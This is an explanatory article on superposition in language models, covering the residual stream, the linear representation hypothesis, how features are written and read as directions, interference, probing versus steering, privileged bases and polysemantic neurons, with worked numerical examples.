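# Superposition: how language models store more features than they have dimensions

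## Neurons, features and the residual stream

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is French". A dimension is one entry in the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state. Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers in this field want to describe a language model's state as a set of features, because the raw numbers mean little to a human reader. If superposition occurs in language models, it is a large part of why this is difficult.

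### From a token to a vector

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how such models come to mismatch brackets, gives the usual account of how they handle input and output. The model first looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and combines the entry with information about the token's position to get a list of m numbers. At the end, it multiplies the list for the last token by another learned table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

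The list of numbers that a layer holds for one token is an activation vector. The embedding table has a single entry for "bank", whether the text concerns rivers or money, so the layers in between have to supply whatever the context reveals. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of these layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP part (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation of a layer as two additions. With h for the vector that enters the layer:

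h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer receives h″. (The shorthand leaves out the vectors of earlier tokens, which attention also draws on, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that precedes each part.) Because each layer adds its output to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights. It "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and the paper reports hints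 that some parts of real models do this. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given token, a head scores that token and every earlier one for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It compresses each of these tokens' vectors, often to only 64 or 128 numbers, and takes their weighted average. It then expands the average back to m numbers and adds it to the current token's stream. Because of the compression, one head carries a small part of what the stream holds.

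The MLP does the opposite and expands. It turns the m numbers of the stream into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and then returns to m numbers:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. In the original transformer, σ was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. For example, in a layer of two neurons with inputs (2, −3), the ReLU gives (2, 0), and it would zero the second coordinate whatever the first was.

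The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons by this definition, because no function is applied to each one separately. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model's outputs would stay the same.

### Directions and dot products

If an activation vector had two numbers instead of thousands, you could draw it on paper as a point, or as the arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow (3, 4) is 5 units long. The arrows (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as (3, 4), but their lengths are 10 and 1. A neuron is also a direction in the space of its own layer. In a layer with two neurons, the first is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1).

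The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. When one vector has length one, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it. So (3, 4) extends 5 units along (0.6, 0.8) but 3 along the horizontal axis (1, 0).

The vector (3, 4) extends 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 units along (0.8, −0.6). Two vectors with a dot product of zero are orthogonal, which in two dimensions means they are at right angles. Orthogonality matters because a change along one direction doesn't affect the value along the other. For example, adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to a point doesn't change its dot product with (0.8, −0.6). A plane has room for two mutually orthogonal directions, and a space of m dimensions has room for m.

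Most of a transformer's computation also consists of dot products. Each row of the matrix W₁ contains m weights, and the corresponding neuron's input is the dot product of that row with the stream, plus a constant. Each neuron in an MLP therefore responds to one direction in the stream.

### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that most later work on superposition builds on. They wanted the term to cover all the kinds of properties that researchers had found networks responding to. Their examples from vision models range from curves and dogs' heads to emotions and particular famous people. Their examples from language models include directions for male versus female and singular versus plural, and neurons that help produce certain words.

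Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because it does not separate "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures. Counting only properties that people can understand would exclude any that a network learns before we do. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises, and it would be odd to deny that this was a feature.

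The remaining definition treats a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in one capable vision model after another. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, though they conceded that it was slightly circular. It is also hard to apply because it depends on what a larger network than the one under study would do. They did not permanently adopt any of the three definitions because they thought it was important not to commit to one too early.

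Four years later the question remains open. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They do not specify whether that structure is a straight line or a curved surface. The causal requirement makes the definition stricter, because a direction that merely correlates with French text would fail unless pushing the activation vector along it also made the model behave as though the text were more or less French. Even a direction that passes may not be the model's only representation of the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

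Their definition uses "feature" for the structure inside the model, whereas the older usage meant a property of the input. Here, "feature" means the property. Its feature value, fᵢ, is a number that says how strongly feature i is present on a given input. Its feature direction, wᵢ, is the vector that the model multiplies by fᵢ and adds to the activation vector.

### The linear representation hypothesis

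The claim that joins these terms is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature value:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis in which the directions are fixed and the values vary with the input. The hypothesis requires only that the model represent the result of its computation linearly. Whether a paragraph is sarcastic, for example, may be a complicated function of its words that takes many layers to work out. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what one takes the features to be. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a counterexample may stop being one under a different list of features.

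To explain why a network would represent features as directions, Elhage and colleagues start from the observation that linear maps make up the vast majority of the arithmetic in a neural network, with nonlinear functions in between. A neuron that compares its input with a template gives a larger output the better the match, so such a layer naturally produces a graded amount along one direction. The next layer can use that amount immediately, since a neuron picks out a direction with a single dot product. If the feature were in some nonlinear form, the model would need additional layers to extract it. Directions also help with learning, because what a linear map learns about a direction applies wherever that direction appears, including in combinations absent from the training data.

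These are arguments about convenience. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear representations are possible, but their intuition is that they are generally inefficient for networks. The additive form of the residual stream doesn't settle the matter either. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so further evidence is needed to show that one set of summands corresponds to meaningful properties. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of some concepts. They find good support for the weak version, partly because simple linear classifiers can detect many properties in activation vectors and partly because adding a direction to the vector can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. They cite several counterexamples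 to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

Most features are sparse, meaning that they have the value zero on most inputs, so only a few are active together. For example, few positions in an image contain a dog's head, and few tokens in a text refer to Martin Luther King. If a model has n = 10,000 features and each is active on one token in a thousand, then the number active on a given token, k, is about 10 on average, and all the other terms in the sum are zero. The activation vector itself is usually not sparse, because ten feature directions with nonzero entries throughout are enough to make every coordinate nonzero.

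### Origins of the idea

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and others were already discussing how a network might spread a concept over many units. The idea of superposition comes more directly from work on word vectors, an earlier technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on these lists tracked meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". Arora and colleagues then argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, which they described as lying in "linear superposition". Their model, summarised in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), builds every word vector from a few "atoms" of meaning, chosen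 from a set larger than the number of dimensions. The vectors for "tie" and "bow", for example, might both include an atom for clothing. Researchers who inspected vision networks one neuron at a time also repeatedly found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and some suspected that the networks had more features than neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested this idea with toy models, networks small enough for them to know every feature in advance. Some of these models learned to represent more features than they had dimensions.

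### Two mismatches

This picture leaves us to explain how a full-sized language model stores a feature's value and how later layers recover it. The value is one number, but the state that carries it is a list of thousands of numbers, none of which has to equal the value. If the hypothesis holds, the feature "this text is French" is spread across many coordinates, each of which also holds contributions from other active features.

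The other difficulty is that there may be more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above, yet all the information passing between them goes through the stream. Neurons are not features, and nobody has a full list of the features in any large language model. But the people, places, grammatical forms and subjects that bear on the next word plausibly number far more than a few thousand. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually orthogonal directions, so if the number of features, n, is larger than m, some feature directions must overlap. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis that large language models are in this position.

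## How a single number is written into a vector and read back

Suppose a layer computes a value of 3 for the feature "this text is French". The residual stream has no coordinate reserved for this feature, so the layer multiplies the value by a fixed direction and adds the product to the stream. If the stream has four dimensions and the direction is w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the layer adds (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5). For a value of 4, it would add (2, −2, 2, 2). The addition changes every coordinate, but always in the same proportions, so everything the layer can add for this feature lies on one line and has one degree of freedom.

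A later layer gets the number back with a dot product: (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5)·(0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = 3, although no coordinate of the stream equals 3. The dot product would be enough to recover the number if French were the only thing in the stream.

### Signal, interference and residual

In practice the activation vector is the sum f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ from the linear representation hypothesis, plus a remainder r that the features don't account for.

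A later layer reads feature i with a readout direction vᵢ. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the reading splits into three parts:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·r

Shi and colleagues call these parts signal, cross-talk and residual. The signal is the feature value times a constant, and it equals the feature value when vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. The cross-talk is the interference: each other active feature contributes its own value times the overlap between its direction and the readout. A positive overlap inflates the reading and a negative one deflates it. If French has the value 3, "legal text" has the value 2 with an overlap of 0.1, and "question" has the value 4 with an overlap of −0.05, the reading is 3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 3. Here the errors happen to cancel. Inactive features add nothing, so sparsity limits the interference. (How small the overlaps can be when n exceeds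 m is a question for the next section but one.)

The split between interference and the residual depends on the list of features. If a researcher adds a newly identified feature to the list, its contribution moves from the residual to the interference, but the reading stays the same.

### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which the geometry gets interesting, an arrangement that some of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues also learned. Three directions of length one lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

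w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Feature values are zero or positive, and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The first is correct and the other two are interference. Because the interference is negative, a ReLU sets it to zero, leaving the exact values t, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore store three features without error when only one is active at a time.

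The scheme reads back wrong values when more than one feature is active. If the first two both have the value t, the readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU outputs half the true value for each of those two. If all three have the value t, the directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same vector, so no later computation can distinguish the two inputs.

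The vector no longer holds enough information to recover the features' values when all three are active, but if only two are active, subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct values of t, t and 0. A single ReLU neuron can't do this calculation. Both failures are rare if the features are sparse and independent. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, two or more are active together on about three inputs in a million.

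Interference can also be positive, and then a ReLU alone doesn't remove it. Elhage and colleagues therefore let their toy models add a learned constant before the ReLU. With a constant of −0.2, a stray reading of 0.1 becomes zero, but readings that stay positive also shrink, so a true reading of 1 becomes 0.8.

The nonlinearity matters for researchers too, since they often test for a feature with a linear readout. Shi and colleagues describe two independent on-off features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU reads both correctly unless both are on at once. The best linear readout accounts for only half the variance of each, however sparse the features are. A poor score on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

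### Reading along a different direction

Elhage and colleagues used the same vector to write each feature and to read it back, partly to make clear which direction belonged to which feature. In a language model, the weights that write to the stream are separate from those that read from it, so vᵢ need not equal wᵢ.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature to illustrate why a feature often should not be read along its own direction. Suppose cat has the direction (1, 0) and happy has (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 5 then has the activation vector 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). The dot product with cat's own direction is 5 instead of 2, because the two directions overlap. The readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 5 − 3 = 2, because it is orthogonal to happy's direction and has a dot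 product of 1 with cat's. Similarly, (0, 1.25) reads happy as 5.

Two feature directions can overlap without interfering if each readout is orthogonal to the other feature's direction, but the readouts must then be longer. The readout for cat, (1, −0.75), has length 1.25, so it magnifies any residual that lies along it. If happy's direction were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to cat's, the readout for cat would need a length of about 3.6. The best readout balances interference against residual, and it depends on how often the features occur together as well as on their directions.

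No choice of readouts can remove all interference once features outnumber dimensions. For example, if three feature directions in a plane add up to zero, any readout that gives the first feature a signal of 1 must have overlaps with the other two that add up to −1. The readout can put the whole −1 on one of them, but it can't make both overlaps zero.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a readout can be almost orthogonal to the feature direction it reads. They start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors and use each one as both the feature direction and the readout for one feature. Then they add the same long vector a to every feature direction, and another long vector b, nearly orthogonal to a, to every readout. The feature directions now all point almost the same way, as do the readouts, but the readings hardly change because a and b contribute almost nothing to the dot products. This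 works only with long vectors, because if feature directions and readouts both have a length close to one, each readout must nearly align with its feature direction to give a dot product near 1. The construction is artificial, but it shows that two features with similar directions are not necessarily hard to tell apart. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features, also learn separate vectors for reading and writing.

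### What the number means

The 3 in the French example is partly a convention, because 3 along w, 6 along w/2 and −3 along −w all describe the same vector. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every feature direction a length of one. For features that are present or absent, they usually fix the sign by requiring values to be zero or positive. The value is then the distance that the feature moves the activation vector.

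Even so, the unit of a feature's value depends on the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much activation vectors vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so coordinates typically deviated from their mean by about 0.1 and by 60 to 80, respectively. A feature value of 3 would be large in the LLaMA model and negligible in the Gemma model.

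Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention or MLP part, complicates the reading further. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is its length divided by √m. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which we can absorb into the readout direction. What the layer actually computes is therefore

√m (vᵢ·h) / ‖h‖

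where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The signal, the interference and the residual all shrink as the vector grows. Leave out the factor √m, and suppose that French contributes 3 along its direction while everything else in the stream is orthogonal to it and has length 4. The total length is 5 and the reading is 0.6. If everything else had length 10, the reading would fall to about 0.29, although the text would be just as French. An orthogonal feature causes no interference in the numerator, but it still lowers the reading through the denominator.

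A positive reading stays positive after the division, and the ratio between two readings of the same token stays the same. But the division can change whether a reading exceeds a fixed number, which is the comparison a neuron makes when it adds a constant before its ReLU. A constant that filters out interference at one token may let it through at another where the vector was shorter before the division. The older version of layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first, so a later layer can't read anything that lies along (1, 1, …, 1).

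Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer. If an early layer writes a feature and no later layer reinforces it, the feature's normalised reading tends to shrink. For the same reason, when a researcher adds a vector of fixed length to the stream, it has less effect where the stream vector is longer. Sadeghi and Becker allow for this by scaling the vector they add in proportion to the length of the activation vector.

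### Directions that detect and directions that change behaviour

Researchers can look for directions by fitting a probe, a readout that predicts from activation vectors whether a text has some property. They can also look by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its activations and seeing how the output changes. A probe estimates something like vᵢ, while steering needs something like wᵢ.

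*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the directions for writing and reading a feature are related at the end of the model. The score of a word y is h·u_y, where h is the final hidden vector and u_y is the word's unembedding vector, its entry in the unembedding matrix. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h·(u_queen − u_king), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a readout for female versus male. If the differences for other such pairs, such as "woman" and "man", point the same way, one direction can be used to read gender in any context.

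The steering vector for gender should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is in French. Its dot product with the gender readout must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the readouts for those other concepts must be zero. These are the conditions we used in the cat and happy example to find a readout from the feature directions, but here we use them to find a feature direction from the readouts.

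To find that vector, Park and colleagues needed a way to measure angles that makes the readouts of independent concepts orthogonal. The ordinary dot product between unembedding vectors isn't guaranteed to do this, because the model's scores don't determine the angles between those vectors. If you multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and multiply h by the inverse of A's transpose, every score stays the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, xᵀMy, with the matrix M chosen to make those readouts orthogonal. The steering vector for a concept with readout v is then Mv. They estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They reason that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you little about whether it refers to a woman. Their assumptions allow a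 whole family of such matrices, and they chose the simplest because they had no principle for picking one.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. For all but one (the relation between a thing and its parts), differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction did not. Adding enough of the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, while barely affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

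Researchers dispute how much this reveals about the model. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this sort of orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Vectors in high dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, and multiplying by an inverse covariance encourages this. The steering results don't answer the objection on their own. Each score is just a dot product with h, so measuring the gender vector's effect on "King" versus "king" essentially means measuring the causal inner product of the two concepts again. The alignment of word pairs is better evidence because it concerns a single concept at a time. In any case, Park and colleagues did not study the intermediate layers, which are the focus of most interpretability research.

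### Which claims depend on the coordinates

Yao and colleagues ask which claims about linear representation would still hold if the coordinates of the activation space changed. Feature directions and readouts are both lists of m numbers, but they transform differently. Suppose every activation vector h becomes Ah + t. A feature direction w then becomes Aw, because it describes a difference between activation vectors and the shift t cancels. A readout must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose to keep giving the same readings (up to a constant, if there is a shift).

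Doubling the first coordinate in the cat and happy example changes cat's direction to (2, 0), happy's to (1.2, 0.8), and cat's readout to (0.5, −0.75). The readout still gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, but the cosine of the angle between the two feature directions rises from 0.6 to 0.83.

Any invertible change of coordinates of this kind preserves the claims that a linear readout can recover a feature and that adding a certain vector turns the feature on. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve claims about angles, such as "these two features are orthogonal". Uniform rescaling doesn't preserve claims about the size of an added vector. The interference vᵢ·wⱼ and the counts n and m are therefore more robust than the overlap between two feature directions, which depends on the coordinates.

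A model's weights can absorb some changes of coordinates, leaving what the model computes unchanged. In a head with ordinary dot-product attention, any invertible linear change to the queries can be undone by a matching change to the keys, and vice versa. The cosine between two of these vectors therefore depends on which of many equivalent settings of the weights the model has. The residual stream allows fewer such changes because layer normalisation divides by a length. Stretching the stream along one axis would change that length by a different factor for each input, which no fixed weights could correct.

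Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that its angles are facts about that model. But they would want to see the same angles in other training runs before anyone drew a general conclusion. Their argument is about what claims mean, and it doesn't establish how much probes and steering vectors differ in real models.

### Probing and steering in practice

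The usual shortcut is to fit a probe and add its vector to the activations. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, averages the unembedding vectors, weighting each by the probability the model gives its word. It adds the probe's vector to this average, then finds the activation vector that would produce the new average. For a small change, this is the same as multiplying the probe's vector by an inverse covariance, as in the 2023 paper, except that likely words count for more. They prove that, of all the ways to bring the probe's reading to a given level, this one changes the model's predictions least.

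They steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs as it continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe directly shifted some probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The proof covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, so it too leaves out the middle of the model.

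Sadeghi and Becker's experiments do cover middle layers. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. The mean difference, at one end of the range, is the average activation vector for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. The probes at the other end correct this difference for how much the activations vary within each group. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the pushes to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

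The best probes ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect and directions between them did better than either, though that advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering. In 59 of 60 cases, across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was.

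The decomposition suggests why. A good probe tilts away from the feature direction to avoid interference, and that tilt is useless or harmful when the probe's vector is added to the residual stream. The mean difference has no such tilt, but it can include the directions of correlated features. If positive reviews also tend to be longer, for example, it includes some of the direction for length.

The directions that detect a feature and those that steer it can differ much more than this. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions that each separated fake cases from real ones almost perfectly. Their cosines with the direction used for intervention were 0.12 and −0.06, while the cosine between unrelated directions would typically be about 0.02 in magnitude. One of the two was a mean difference, so a mean difference does not always make a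 good steering vector. The two detection directions were also nearly orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.11.

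## Why a feature is usually not a single neuron

The linear representation hypothesis allows a feature direction such as (0, 1, 0, 0), which would store the feature's whole value in the second coordinate. A researcher could then read the feature from one number. There is a reason to expect such directions only if a layer's coordinates differ from its other directions. The architecture gives coordinates no special role in the residual stream. It does give them one in the hidden layer of an MLP, but many neurons there are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

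### Rotating the residual stream

Take any rotation R of the stream, and let Rᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Replace every matrix W_write that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, with R W_write. Replace every matrix W_read that reads from it with W_read Rᵀ. Each term in the running sum turns by the same rotation, so the stream now holds Rh where it used to hold h. A later layer computes

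(W_read Rᵀ)(Rh) = W_read h

which is what it computed before. RMSNorm causes no trouble, because a rotation leaves the length of h unchanged and the reading matrices can absorb the learned constants.

The French feature had the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and some rotation maps it to (1, 0, 0, 0). In the rotated model, a text with a French value of 3 and no other active features has 3 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The original and rotated models give the same output for every text, so we have no more reason to call a coordinate of the stream a feature than any other direction.

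Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model after simplifying its normalisation so that no step depended on the axes. Random rotations raised the average loss slightly, but by much less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starting weights.

### Coordinates that stand out anyway

If training had no preference among the axes, a feature would spread over all of them. In a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, it would add about 1/√1280 of its value, or 3 per cent, to a typical coordinate. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer of that model, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in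 a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They also measured kurtosis, which needs no cut-off. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for the normal distribution. If features had random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. The actual kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the axes.

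Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the heavy tails, since the older version treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike made the tails, if anything, heavier. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which could make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, researchers trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and the heavy tails appeared along the axes in which the layers computed but not along those of the stream. When every read and write had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished and performance again did not suffer, so the model doesn't need the unusual coordinates.

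The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales the update to each weight by statistics of that weight's own past gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah only tentatively identified Adam as the cause, and suggested a comparison with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks this scaling. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* makes this comparison and explains the difference with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. SGD gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. In a comment on the work, Caples says that a model trained with SGD has no special axes simply because it is very unlikely to start with features aligned to them. It is still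 unclear how Adam's statistics cause features to align with the axes.

### What makes a neuron different

A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately removes the freedom to rotate. The ReLU turns (2, −3) into (2, 0). Rotating the input by 90 degrees first gives (3, 2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation then gives (2, −3) instead of (2, 0). Reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer, along with their weights, still leaves the network's output the same, as does multiplying a neuron's input by a positive factor and dividing its output weights by the same factor. Neither change mixes one neuron with another.

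The axes of such a layer form a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture treats differently from the rest. This makes it useful for features to align with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, if one neuron represents only French, the layer can add a negative constant before the ReLU to discard weak readings of French without affecting any other feature.

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama families use a gated version of the MLP, where each neuron's value is a product σ(gᵢ)uᵢ of two readings of the stream, one passed through a nonlinear function. The axes are still privileged, but a neuron's value can now be negative as well as positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a neuron with a large positive value responds mainly to one input direction, while the same neuron with a large negative value responds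 mainly to another, nearly orthogonal direction. They therefore count each neuron as two candidate features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide evidence that the privileged axes matter in a real model. They looked for the smallest set of coordinates that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs while all other coordinates of the same kind stayed at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, where the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together. They attribute the gap to the privileged basis, but this is a hypothesis, because the comparison doesn't isolate the basis's effect.

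### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have a monosemantic neuron, one that responds only to that feature.

The reverse inference fails. A neuron can be polysemantic in a layer that has room for every feature, for at least two reasons.

### Orthogonal features at an angle to the neurons

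Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions at 45 degrees to the axes:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (0.71, −0.71)

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 2, the activation vector is (1.41, 1.41). If only the second is active, with the same value, the vector is (1.41, −1.41). The first neuron has the same value in both cases, so its value doesn't show which feature is active, and the second neuron also responds to both features. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, and w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. The dot product of the activation vector with w₁ is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, and rotating the layer's activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own coordinate.

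(A plain ReLU neuron can't output −1.41, but a constant of 2 added to each neuron's input would keep both values positive, and the next layer could subtract it. A gated neuron can be negative anyway.)

For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by what individual neurons respond to. A privileged basis encourages a layer's features to align with its neurons, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives several possible reasons why they might not. Training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best. When features are sparse, misalignment does harm on few inputs, so there is little pressure to correct it. A network may also use one neuron for two properties that tend to occur together in the data, including when people don't notice the correlation.

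Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximating each square with straight pieces. When four neurons learned this task, they responded to sums and differences of x and y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features here, and the post accepts that this is partly a matter of perspective. It also concedes that correlations and mixtures of this kind don't explain neurons that respond strongly to plainly unrelated things.

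### Incidental polysemanticity

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by accident, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Their earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a toy model with n features and at least as many neurons. The model stores each feature along a direction wᵢ, reads it back along the same direction and applies a ReLU to the result. Only one feature is active on each training input. The hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so Lecomte and colleagues create a privileged basis by penalising the sum of the absolute values of its activations. This sum depends on the axes, so rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises it from 1 to about 1.4.

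Every wᵢ starts as a random vector. Training then pushes in two opposing ways on each of its entries. The need to reproduce the feature makes an entry grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every entry at the same constant rate. Entries larger than

λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

grow and smaller ones shrink, where λ is the strength of the penalty. As wᵢ approaches length one, this threshold rises and eliminates more entries until only one is left. Usually this is the entry that happened to be largest at the start, so chance largely decides which neuron a feature gets.

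Two features have a probability of 1/m of starting with their largest entries on the same neuron. If the entries have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them is driven off that neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the neuron can represent one feature with positive values and the other with negative values. The output ReLU removes the negative reading, so the arrangement costs nothing and training has no reason to undo it. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

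n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

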